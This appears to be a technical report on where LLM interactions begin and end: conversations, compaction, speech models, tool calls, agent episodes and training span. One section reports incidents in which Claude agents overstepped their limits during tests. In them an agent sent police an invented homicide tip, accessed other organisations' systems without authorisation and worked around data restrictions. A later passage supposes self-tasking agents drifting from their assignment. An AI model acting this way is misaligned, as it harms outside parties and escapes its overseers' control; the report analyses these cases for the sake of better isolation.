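In a smaller experiment, the simulated user ended a piecemeal conversation by restating all the pieces in one message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received only a list of the pieces. The final message had the same content as the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come mainly from the earlier conversation.

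In the piecemeal version, the conversation includes the model's own replies. For five pieces u₁ to u₅ and replies a₁ to a₄, the input to the last generation is u₁ a₁ u₂ a₂ u₃ a₃ u₄ a₄ u₅. In the list version, the input is u₁ u₂ u₃ u₄ u₅.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models, some of them newer. On a scale from 0 to 1, piecemeal delivery lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for the other three. To test how much the model's earlier replies matter, they then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

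The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. Some of these would have changed on any rerun, since even repeated runs at temperature zero sometimes gave different results. To separate the replacement's effect from this variation, Li and colleagues reran the last answer in 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, with and without the replacement. The average score was 0.358 higher with it. This gain is much larger than the overall gain of 0.027, as one would expect, because the 40 conversations were chosen for having gone badly.

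The same user messages can therefore lead to different results depending on what the model wrote between them. The objector is still right when all of the user's messages are fixed in advance, like the keystrokes on Cockshott and Michaelson's tape. The session is then a function of those messages and the random seed, though not the same function as the one that answers a single long message, because the breaks between messages are part of its input. Real users don't fix their messages in advance. Even the simulated user of Laban and colleagues, a small language model, chose each piece to fit the conversation so far.

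The fall in performance doesn't determine whether the session is reactive. Even if a future model did equally well with one message or five, its users would still read each reply before writing the next message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the fall to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that aims to close the gap in models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Newer evidence of the fall is less clear. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the judge did not see tool results from earlier requests, which may have affected its grades.

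### Compaction

A long session can outgrow the model's context window. *Compaction* replaces the older part of the history with something shorter. In the automatic version that OpenAI offers, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens.
2. The context grows past the threshold.
3. The server produces a *compaction item*, which carries forward important information and reasoning in fewer tokens.
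4. The server removes older content from the context, and the model continues with the item in its place.
5. The caller includes the item in the next request and can leave out everything that came before it.

The item is encrypted, and OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

The user's screen may still show every message, including those the model no longer receives. If C(h) is the compacted history, the next reply comes from

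p(a | C(h), u)

instead of p(a | h, u). Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy near the start of a long session and asks for a cake recipe near the end. The user can scroll up and find the allergy, but the model can take it into account only if the item preserved it.

The visible transcript can therefore be the whole state of the session only until the first compaction, and only for models without hidden reasoning. After compaction, the state consists of the item and whatever the server has kept or added since. A request that includes the item is still a complete input in the sense of the first question. But an investigator who has the request can only resend it, and cannot read the item to find out whether it mentions the allergy.

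What survives compaction can also depend on how it was triggered. If a developer has added a tool partway through the session, automatic compaction saves the tool's description in the item. Manual compaction does not, so the developer has to supply the tool again. Two sessions with the same visible messages could therefore continue with different tools.

Compaction can happen partway through a response. If the input is x and the model has written u₀ so far, it then samples the rest, v, from p(v | C(x, u₀)) instead of p(v | x, u₀). The earlier result that cutting and resuming a generation leaves the distribution of replies unchanged does not cover this case.

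Haq (2026) drops the transcript altogether in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*. GPT-2, a small, old model, receives clues one at a time, each of which rules out some candidates for a secret code. It then has to name the code without any of the clues in its context. The software carries information forward in only 64 numbers, which it updates after each clue, so the system has an explicit, fixed-size state like the wristwatch's. The system was 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than a version that read the full transcript when there were 16 candidates, and 20.9 points less accurate when there were 32.

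### Memory between sessions

Many products do not start each session with an empty transcript. A product can simply keep using the same stored record to carry information over. OpenAI's conversation objects, for example, work across sessions, devices and jobs, and they are exempt from the 30-day limit that applies to stored responses by default. When a product reuses a record this way, a session that looks new to the user continues the old one.

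Software can also save notes, such as "the user is vegetarian", and add them to the input of later sessions:

(notes, user's messages) → (replies, new notes)

Each generation still depends only on its input, but when a user types "What should I cook tonight?" into an empty window, that question is only part of the input, and the answer may be different in May than in March. A session of this kind fails the fourth question, which an ordinary session could pass. A unit that leaves no carried state outside it would have to include every session that shares the notes, possibly years of them.

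### Speech models that listen while they speak

A text session has messages and replies, but sessions with some speech models have neither. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) distinguishes *half-duplex* systems, which alternate between listening and speaking, from *full-duplex* systems, which can do both at once.

*Moshi* (2024) introduced the first full-duplex conversational language model that works in real time. It has no speaker turns: "it always listens and always generates sound, either speech or silence". As *RetroThinker* (2026) explains, Moshi divides sound into frames of 80 milliseconds. Each forward pass takes in the user's sound, the model's own sound and a running text of what the model is saying. One frame has the form

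(history, 80 ms of the user's sound) → (longer history, 80 ms of the model's sound)

A program in a synchronous language such as LUSTRE runs in much the same way. At each tick of a clock, it reads its inputs, updates its state and produces its outputs before the next tick. The absence of a signal also counts as an input, as two minutes without a button press did for the wristwatch.

Full-duplex models have since reached ordinary users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced that one now runs ChatGPT Voice. Many times per second, the model's output determines whether it speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026) describes another system that alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output.

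Frame length is a design choice. According to *D2* (2026), the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 uses one-second frames and performs much worse if they are shortened to a tenth of a second.

| System | Length of one frame | Frames in a ten-minute call |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 80 ms | 7,500 |
| Thinking Machines' model | 200 ms | 3,000 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1 s | 600 |

A single frame does nearly as well on the five questions as a forward pass, provided the history counts as part of its input. That history has to be stored between frames. Thinking Machines' system uses the stored-transcript design for this: each frame is a separate request, sent five times per second, and the server appends it to a sequence that stays in the chip's memory.

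The call as a whole is more reactive than a text session. While a text reply streams, the user can only stop it, but in a full-duplex call anything the user says can change the rest of the model's sentence. The environment also sets the pace, which is what Halbwachs required of a reactive system in the narrow sense. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a live system must deliver every audio frame on schedule, whereas OpenAI's older, turn-based system could tolerate some delay.

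The comparison with a synchronous program has limits. A late frame is less serious in a phone call than in an aircraft. The software that carries GPT-Live's audio can stretch the sound slightly to cover a gap, then play faster to catch up. A typical control program also has a state of fixed size, while a speech model's history grows with every frame. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* notes that in long sessions this growth can affect whether and when the model responds.

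GPT-Live compacts the growing history during the call. One running copy of the model keeps generating speech while the system shortens the context and loads it into a second copy. Once the second copy has caught up, it takes over without a break in the sound. A long call may thus pass through several copies of the model.

ChatGPT's screen and some of OpenAI's safety and analytics systems still need separate messages, so a server divides the continuous speech into turns. It uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is. The wording, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. If the model says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, the server may not count that as a message. Different rules for dividing up the speech could therefore produce a different number of turns from the same recording.

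## How tool calls split or extend a generation

In a text chat, the user's messages arrive between replies. A tool call lets new input arrive in the middle of one.

### One call from start to finish

A model can call only the tools that it has been told about. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the developer describes each tool by its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes, and that the server inserts these descriptions into the model's input, where they count as input tokens. The model has also seen many examples of tools in use, with their results, during training. In the Lisbon exchange, a call then goes through these steps:

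1. The model receives the user's question and the description of the weather tool.
2. It writes 80 tokens, ending in a call that names the tool and gives "Lisbon" as the location.
3. The generation halts.
4. Software outside the model reads the name and the location and sends a request to the weather service.
5. The software adds the forecast to the transcript, labelled with the identifier of the call it answers.
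6. The forward passes start again on the longer transcript, and the model writes its 50-token answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour briefly: "The model never runs anything on its own."

The network itself doesn't force the halt in step 3. Users of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a model with public weights, saw this when they changed its list of stop tokens. The model ends each call with a special token. If that token is on the list, the generation stops after the first call, so a question about the weather in San Francisco and Japan produced a call for San Francisco only. When users removed the token from the list, the model could write several calls in a row, but it didn't reliably stop after them. In one user's example, it wrote two calls to calculate the resistance of a copper and an aluminium wire, then explained the answer without receiving either result.

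Serving software can also detect the end of a call from its format, usually JSON, which encloses data in curly brackets. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (Norgren, 2026) describes a server that counts the brackets and ends the generation shortly after the last one closes. This saves 20% to 40% of the tokens per turn in tasks with chains of calls, because models otherwise tend to add text after a call.

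A halt at a tool call differs from a halt at a length limit. Let x be the input, c everything the model writes up to the end of the call, r the result and a the answer. If w is the state of the world when the tool runs, the probability of the whole exchange is

p(c | x) · E(r | c, w) · p(a | x, c, r)

The model supplies the first and last factors, and the environment E, here the weather service, supplies the middle one. The probability of the answer therefore can't be calculated from the model and the question alone. When a length limit cuts a reply, by contrast, every factor comes from the model.

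### Two ways to run the same tool

In step 4, either the caller's software or the model provider's can run the tool. If the caller runs it, the first response ends with the tool call, and the caller has to send the forecast in a second request. If the provider runs it, the provider's server gets the forecast and lets the model continue, so the caller sends only one request and receives one response, which contains the tool call, the forecast and the answer.

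| | Caller runs the weather tool | Provider runs the weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the question about rain | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens the model writes in each | 80 and 50 | 130 |
| Requests for the question about clothes | 1 | 1 |
| Requests in total | 3 | 2 |
| Forward passes, at one per token | 160 | 160 |
| Point at which the forecast arrives | After token 80 | After token 80 |

When the provider runs the tool, a tool call still leads to a second request, but the provider's own software sends it, so the process looks like a single uninterrupted generation. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's service when a model uses a provider-run command line. The service forwards the model's command to a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and puts the output into the model's next request.

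According to OpenAI's *Shell*, this tool's commands can run in a container that OpenAI manages or on the developer's own machine. Either way, the record uses the same two types of entry, one for the model's commands and one for their output. For models with public weights, whoever sets up the server can choose where tools run. For example, SGLang can connect gpt-oss to a tool server that supplies web search and Python.

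The number of requests therefore depends on who runs the tool, not on what the model does. Who runs the tool also changes the answers to the five questions. When the caller runs it, each request contains everything its response depends on, and no input arrives partway through. When the provider runs it, the forecast arrives partway through the single request, which fails the first two questions. Moving the tool from the provider's servers to the caller's would make every request pass those two questions without changing what the model writes.

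The boundary still matters to the program calling the model. If the program receives a tool call before the tool runs, it can check the call, ask a person for approval or refuse to run it.

### Pauses, mixed responses and lost files

Some exchanges fit neither column of the table. When a provider-run loop pauses at Anthropic's default limit of ten rounds, the caller continues it by sending the paused response back unchanged, with no new user message. A research task of 25 rounds would take three requests, of ten, ten and five rounds. Anthropic's *Server tools* says the limit is higher for batch requests, so the same task might need fewer of them. If a pause falls between a tool call and its result, the server runs the tool at the start of the next request.

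A model can also call a provider-run tool and a caller-run tool at the same time. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for a summary of an online article and for the name of the operating system on the user's computer. Claude writes two calls together, one to fetch the article and one to run a command:

1. The server returns both calls to the caller without fetching the article.
2. The caller runs the command and sends back its output.
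3. The server fetches the article and lets Claude continue.
4. The next response begins with the article, followed by Claude's answer.

The call to fetch the article is in one response and its result is in another, even though the provider ran the tool. If the caller took an hour to run the command, Claude would read the article as it stood an hour after the call. The server also rejects any comment the caller adds to the command's output, because the comment would end Claude's turn while the fetch was still pending.

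Files add a kind of state that the transcript may not contain. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a provider-run container in which Claude can run programs and save files. Every request gets a new container unless the caller returns the identifier of an earlier one. In the documentation's example, the first request has Claude save a random number in a file, and the second has it read the number and calculate its square. The number need not appear anywhere in the transcript, so the second request has the form

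(transcript, files) → (response, new files)

Without the identifier, the files are missing. This can also happen mid-task if the caller resumes a paused turn without the identifier. Claude then continues with a transcript that mentions files its container doesn't have. With the identifier, the files can last up to 30 days after the container is created.

In all these cases the model writes each call. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a different method, in which the model writes a program that makes the calls. For example, to find out which of 20 employees have overspent their budgets, Claude can write one script that looks up each employee's expenses, compares them with the limit and prints the names of those who exceeded it. The individual results go to the script, so Claude receives only the names.

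If the caller runs the lookup tool and the script makes its calls one at a time, the script pauses at each call until the caller sends the result. That takes 21 requests, one to start and one for each of the 20 results. But the model writes text only twice, once for the script and once for the answer. Each of the 19 requests in between returns the script's next call without the model writing any tokens. Requests can therefore outnumber the stretches of text the model writes. When the provider runs the tool loop, one request can include many such stretches.

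### What different tools add

Tools also differ in how they affect the input, the state and the outside world. The unit here is everything from the user's question to the finished answer, including any tool calls.

| Tool | Input from outside | Carried state | Effect before the answer | If the call runs twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | None | None | Same result |
| Web search | The pages as they are at that moment | None | None that matters | Possibly different pages |
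| File write | Usually only a confirmation | The file, if it is kept | A new or changed file, if it is kept | Usually the same file |
| Email | Usually only a confirmation | None in the software | A sent email | Two emails |

All four end by themselves, unless the tool hangs.

A calculator can be *folded into* the function. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token, and write f for a whole generation and k for the calculator:

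c = f(x)

a = f(x, c, k(c))

If x is a request for the sum of 1,234 and 5,678, then c is a call with those two numbers and k(c) is 6,912. The result arrives partway through, but the call fully determines it. Because k never changes, the answer depends only on x, and the two steps together are one function from question to answer. A user could not distinguish this function from a model that did the sum without a tool. A program that Claude runs in a new container without internet access can also be treated as part of one function, if it uses neither the clock nor random numbers.

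For a web search, k has a second argument:

a = f(x, c, k(c, w_t))

Here w_t is the state of the web at time t, when the search runs. The web may change before then, so it shouldn't be counted as part of the input from the start. If the weather service updates its forecast at noon, a question sent at 11:59 that leads to a search at 12:01 will get the new forecast. A fixed archive doesn't change, so a search of it can be folded in like a calculator.

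Whether writing a file has an outside effect depends on where the file is. If it is in a container that nobody uses again, a crash leaves nothing to repair. A file on the user's computer is both an outside effect and carried state, because a later run may read it. Repeating a call that writes the same contents to the same place is harmless unless someone has changed the file in the meantime, but repeating a call that adds a line to a list adds the line twice.

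Sending an email fails the fifth question, about outside effects, even though the tool's result adds almost nothing to the model's input. In OpenAI's sample code, the email function returns only the status "sent". If the provider runs the tool and the connection fails after the email is sent but before the caller receives the response, the caller can't tell whether the email went out, and repeating the request may send a second one. If the caller runs the tool, its program can save the status and, after a failed connection, resend only the next request to the model, so the recipient gets one email.

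The model can also cause repeats. When a script calls a caller-run tool, the script waits about four minutes for the result before reporting an error, and Anthropic notes that Claude then typically retries the call. If an email tool took five minutes to respond, the first email might still go out, followed by a second. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* tell the model not to repeat completed calls or take actions with side effects from within a script. A model may not always follow instructions, so a firmer safeguard is for the email software to refuse a second confirmation for the same order number. The call's identifier would not work because a retried call gets a new one.

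### Recording and replaying tool results

Developers often want to run an exchange again, to find an error or to test a change. They can make a web search repeatable, and an email harmless, by recording what the tools returned:

1. During the original run, the software saves every call and its result in order.
2. During the rerun, it compares each new call with the next one in the recording.
3. If they match, it gives the model the saved result and does not run the tool.
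4. If they differ, it stops and reports the difference.

As long as the calls match, the exchange has the form

(question, random seed, recording) → answer

The recorded forecast is now a fixed input, and the recorded email call returns "sent" without sending anything. If an agent deleted the wrong file, an investigator could rerun the episode without putting any other files at risk.

The model's outputs have to be repeatable too. Norgren's server computes the random seed from the prompt text, so identical prompts produce identical outputs at any temperature, and it stores up to 1,024 complete responses to return when a prompt is repeated. This helps with a replay, because the saved tool results keep the later prompts identical. It does not make a live retry safe, because if a stored response contains a call to send an email, software that runs the call again will send the email again.

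A recording covers only the tool calls from the first run. If the rerun includes a new call for the weather in Porto, the recording contains no forecast to return. Cockshott and Michaelson's tape of keystrokes had the same limit. Calls can change because of random sampling, rounding differences that change the outcome of a near-tie, a reworded prompt or a new version of the model. If each of ten calls has an independent 2% chance of changing, only about 82% of reruns match the recording in all ten calls.

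The software could also save the model's own text and play it back, so the calls would always match, but a developer would learn nothing about what a changed prompt or a new model would do. A looser matching rule helps a little, for instance by treating "Lisbon" and "Lisbon, Portugal" as the same place. For a call about Porto, the software has to query the real weather service, which may no longer provide the forecast it gave that day, or use a simulated service whose answers are only guesses.

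## Testing the agent episode

A tool result comes from outside the generation it interrupts, but it can come from inside an agent episode, because the episode includes the tool calls.

### The case for counting by task

Someone who reports a bug wants it fixed and has little reason to care how many times the agent ran the tests. Benchmarks often score only the result too. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 100 tasks that each involved reorganising code across several files. An agent built on GPT-4 averaged almost 60 actions per task, but each attempt counted as one success or failure, depending on whether the finished code passed every test for that task.

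Developers who train agents may also give one reward for a whole task, and some subscriptions limit the number of tasks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run saved tasks with a feature called routines. According to *Claude Code Routines*, when the feature launched in April 2026, the Pro plan allowed 5 runs a day and the plans for teams allowed 25.

The amount of work in one episode can affect the result. Gautam and colleagues took tasks that their GPT-4 agent had solved separately, joined them in groups of three and ran each group as a single task. The agent solved none of the groups. For this agent, three tasks in one episode were not equivalent to three episodes, though current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may do better.

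### A coding agent in a sealed container

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A harness copies the program's repository (its code and tests) into a container with no internet connection and gives a coding agent the bug report. The agent has to return a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add. The episode might go like this:

1. The agent searches for the code that handles dates and reads one of the files it finds.
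2. It writes a test that sets the date to 29 February, runs it and gets the crash.
3. It corrects the calculation and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an older one about yearly reminders now fails.
4. It changes the reminder code and runs the tests again. They all pass.
5. It writes a closing message. The harness saves the patch and deletes the container.

The episode is internally a reactive process, because the agent changes the reminder code only after seeing a test fail. Gautam and colleagues describe such a run as a sequence (a₁, ω₁, …, a_N, ω_N), where each a is an action and each ω is what the agent observes afterwards. The observations are partial, because an agent that opens a file sees only that file, and repositories in their benchmark had more than 2,300 files on average.

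From outside, the same episode has a much simpler form:

(bug report, repository) → patch

This works because every observation comes from inside the container. Let R be the original copy of the repository and k the software in the container. Then

ω_i = k(R, a₁, …, a_i)

The repository and the agent's own actions fully determine what the agent observes, so the container can be treated as part of a function, just as a calculator can. The only difference is that the container has a memory, which nobody but the agent changes.

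The episode passes the first of the five questions if its input also includes the installed software, the model version, the random seed, any budget and the container's clock. The clock matters because some of the calendar's tests may give different results on 28 February and 1 March. The model usually runs on a server outside the container, so batching and caching can still change a token, which can change the rest of the run.

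No outside input arrives during the episode, which settles the second question. No state carries over, because the harness deletes the container. A crash also leaves no outside effects to undo, although starting again can take a long time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications whose runs took from seconds to several hours. The third question has the weakest answer, because the agent might keep trying until a budget runs out.

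The seal also changes what a user must require of the agent. If the agent deletes half the repository by mistake and restores it before writing the patch, the user loses nothing, so the user can judge the agent by the patch alone. If the agent worked directly on the user's computer, the user would also want it never to delete a file that it could not restore. This requirement is a safety property in Manna and Pnueli's sense, because it applies at every moment of the run.

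### How large episodes are

Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Talaria*, analysed 445 completed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents resolve real problem reports from open-source projects. The median run made 11 model calls, 95% of runs made at most 49, and the longest made 187. The runs made 7,386 calls in total, an average of 16.6 each.

The median call had an input of 25,000 tokens, most of them usually repeated from the previous call. Between calls, the tools typically took only 0.39 seconds. Inputs can be much larger in long sessions. In one session that Chang and colleagues followed, the model received 166,721 tokens at step 261 and wrote 151.

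An episode also builds up data outside the transcript. Chang and colleagues found that the KV cache of a single Claude Code session, running on a large open model, could take up 11 GB. Agents run commands in isolated environments called *sandboxes*. Their median peak memory use was about 0.8 GB, but one sandbox needed 28 GB while it compiled and tested a program.

Servers usually handle each model call as a separate request, so they may have to recompute an agent's cache after a tool call. While the tool runs, the server may delete the cache to make room for other requests, or it may send the agent's next call to a machine that doesn't have it. Meng and colleagues found that a model with 235 billion weights took 4.3 seconds to recompute 25,000 tokens, about eleven times as long as the typical wait for a tool.

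They therefore argue that a server should schedule whole sessions, which this report calls episodes. In one experiment, three large models took turns on a single server while it replayed 30 recorded episodes. The improved version readmitted returning episodes before switching to the next model, kept copies of their caches in ordinary memory and switched models faster. The median time to complete an episode fell from 1,000 seconds to 189.

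*ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal. Its server keeps a record of each "agentic program", including its context length, its tool environments and whether it is reasoning or waiting for a tool. When memory runs short, the server pauses programs that are waiting for tools. In tests with several kinds of agent, the server handled 1.5 to 3.6 times as much work as existing systems in the same time.

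These gains are a good reason to group calls by episode, but they don't establish that an episode is one input-output unit. A server also gains from grouping requests from different travellers who use the same travel app, and nobody would call those travellers' questions one computation. The files that an agent changes during an episode are better evidence that the episode is one unit. Chang and colleagues distinguish *performance state*, which a server can delete with only a delay, from *correctness state*, which it cannot delete without breaking the task. The KV cache is performance state, apart from the small rounding effects. The half-repaired calendar is correctness state, because if it were deleted, the next model call would continue from a transcript describing changes that were no longer in the files.

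### Removing the seal

Few agents in use are as isolated as the one repairing the calendar. The table adds one connection to the outside world at a time and lists the questions the episode then fails.

| Added to the sealed episode | What might happen | Questions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet, for reading only | The agent looks up how a date library treats leap years | 1 and 2, because the page may change before the agent reads it |
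| Shared files | The agent edits the team's own copy while a colleague is working on it | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Messages to people | The agent asks the person who reported the bug which version they use | 1, 2 and 5 |
| Subagents | A second agent repairs the reminders while the first repairs the dates | None, if both stay in the container and finish before the patch is delivered |
| A user who interrupts | The user writes "leave the reminders alone" | 1 and 2, and also 3 if the user stops the run |

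Shared files cause the most trouble. The colleague's edits are input that arrives during the run, and the agent's edits remain in the files for later runs. If the agent crashes after changing two of three files, the calendar may no longer start for anyone on the team. Giving the agent its own copy and reviewing its patch before adding it to the shared version avoids all of these problems, and software teams already work this way with human programmers.

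When the agent writes to a person, the reply depends on what the agent asks, as in the guessing game. Widening the unit to include the person would make the reply internal to the unit, but the claim would then be about the agent and the person together. The episode also could not be rerun from the same starting point, because nobody can reset the person.

A *subagent* is another agent that the main agent starts to do part of the task. Using subagents doesn't by itself add outside input, because their messages stay within the episode, like messages between parts of a sorting program. But subagents can make the result depend on timing. If two of them edit the same file, the final version may depend on which finishes first, and that can depend on how busy the server is. A subagent may also still be running when the main agent delivers its patch, so the episode can produce its output before it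 ends. If only the main agent's calls count as the episode, each subagent's report is outside input.

Users also interrupt an episode when they approve or refuse a command. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions in which customers used a coding agent, all from a single day. In the median session, the model and tools were working for only 20% of the time between start and finish. For much of the rest, sessions were waiting for an approval, a subagent's result or a further instruction. Most waits lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. Benchmark runs contain no such waits, because no user takes part after the start. The picture of an episode as one task in and one result out therefore comes partly from how benchmarks are built.

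### Test runs that reached real websites

People who test an agent usually want the run to produce only a record of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes runs that also affected real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In separate cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form, ran commands on an outside server and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

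One agent episode took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model used a form to send the police an invented tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the tip went no further.

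That run fails the fifth question. The testers could have deleted their record and started again, but the police would still have had the tip. The police also complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, so the effect lasted much longer than the episode.

In this case, only instructions separated the agent from the outside world. In four other incidents, the people responsible believed there was a real barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anyone relying on the test's description would have wrongly concluded that the episode could have no outside effects.

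How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. Those runs were hacking exercises with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary office work. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs, and found no other incidents as serious. But many of those transcripts came from tests unrelated to hacking, so they don't provide a comparable rate either.

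Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A network with no route out isolates an agent much more securely than an instruction not to use one. To judge a claim that an agent ran in isolation, a reader needs to know what enforced the isolation and whether anyone checked it.

### Agents without a clear start or end

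Claude Code's routines can start work with nobody present. A routine consists of a saved prompt, one or more repositories and the connections to other services that the agent may use. Anthropic lists three kinds of trigger: a schedule, a request from another program, and an event on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code.

One of Anthropic's examples is a task that goes through all the changes a team has accepted since the last run, looks for documentation that those changes may have made out of date and proposes updates. Each run starts and ends, but "since the last run" makes the next run depend on when the previous one took place:

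(repository, time of last run) → (proposed updates, new time of last run)

This is carried state, even if the model starts each run with an empty transcript.

Episode boundaries are harder to draw when events trigger the agent. Suppose a routine is triggered when a developer opens a *pull request* (a proposed change) on GitHub, and four updates follow. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes one session for each pull request, including later comments and test failures, so all five events would belong to one session. *Automate work with routines*, a set of notes on the product's documentation, describes a separate session for every event, which would make five. The product may have changed between the two descriptions.

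With one session, the agent receives new input for as long as the pull request stays open, so the session fails the second and third questions, as a chat session does. With five sessions, each receives its event at the start and can end by itself. But if the agent finds in the first session that a test is unreliable, it can use that finding in later sessions only if it recorded it somewhere, perhaps in a comment on the pull request. Splitting the work into shorter units moves such information from the transcript to carried state.

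An agent can also choose its own next task. The model that sent the false tip did so in a small way, because the people running the test had not specified what it should do on each page. A standing agent could go further and finish each run by writing the assignment for the next:

(taskₙ, stateₙ) → (resultₙ, taskₙ₊₁, stateₙ₊₁)

Every run could have a definite input and result, like the calendar repair. The sequence of runs would still have no final output and would continue until the agent wrote no further task or someone switched it off. People who judge only single runs may also miss a gradual drift from the first assignment, since in each run the agent may do exactly the task it wrote in the previous one.

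### Who declares an episode finished

The *model* can end the episode by writing a message without a tool call, after which the harness stops calling it. This is the simplest method, but the model may be wrong. For example, it could write that the calendar works after testing only one leap year.

Other software may act on that announcement. When Kang and colleagues' server receives the signal that a program has ended, it deletes the program's sandbox. In their tests of an ordinary set-up without this signal, the sandboxes of finished programs stayed on disk until they exceeded the system's capacity. A server that receives only separate requests can't distinguish an agent waiting for a tool from one that has finished. Chang and colleagues recommend that harnesses report "waiting" as a third condition, besides running and finished, so that a server can move a waiting session's data to cheaper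 storage without losing it.

A *test* can provide a more independent check. A harness can run the tests whenever the agent signals that it has finished, and have it continue if any fail. The tests are then part of the episode, and their results are further observations. In *RefactorBench*, by contrast, the tests run on the finished patch, so they grade the episode but don't determine when it ends.

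Repeated attempts make a weak test less reliable. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of bad patches, and an agent that can't find the real fault submits ten different bad patches in turn. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If an episode ends as soon as a test passes, a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence of success than a pass on the first. A second set of tests that the agent never sees would help check whether it succeeded.

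A *budget* ends an episode whether or not the work is complete. Gautam and colleagues allowed each task $10 of model use. Claude Code has a command that repeats a prompt inside an open session, and according to *Claude Scheduled Tasks*, such a task expires after seven days. A prompt repeated every ten minutes would run 1,008 times in that period without getting closer to a final result.

The kind of budget also affects what counts as input. If the limit is in dollars, a price cut lets the agent make more calls, so the same bug report may lead to a better patch. If the limit is in minutes, server speed matters, as it did for the chess program.

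When an agent runs in a sealed container, the harness can discard any unfinished work once the budget runs out. But an agent working on shared files may by then have changed the date code but not the reminders, and someone has to finish the repair or undo it.

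## Checking the span over which the model was trained

The unit in which people use a model can differ from the one in which its developer trained it. A developer might reward a model for whole repair jobs of a hundred calls each, then sell it as a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Each reply is a single generation, but it comes from weights that training adjusted according to the results of entire jobs.

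The *training span* is the stretch of text or action over which one score can affect the weights. It matters because training reinforces whatever improves the score. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a vague question at once or first ask what the user means. The quick answer may score higher if people rate each reply by itself, but the clarifying question may score higher if they rate the whole conversation, because it leads to a better answer later.

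### The next-token loss

Most language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict existing text. For a text x₁ to xₙ, training reduces a number called the *loss*:

L = −log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term scores one prediction. A probability of 0.9 for the right token adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The training software then computes the *gradient*, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

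Although the loss scores each prediction separately, attention connects the computations behind them. Position 3 uses keys and values from positions 1 and 2, so a change in the computation at position 1 can alter the prediction at position 3. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by treating each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient for three positions has six terms:

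- ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃, the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction
- ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂, the effect of earlier computations on later predictions

A text with 64 positions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts don't measure how large the terms are. The training span in pretraining is therefore the whole text rather than one token.

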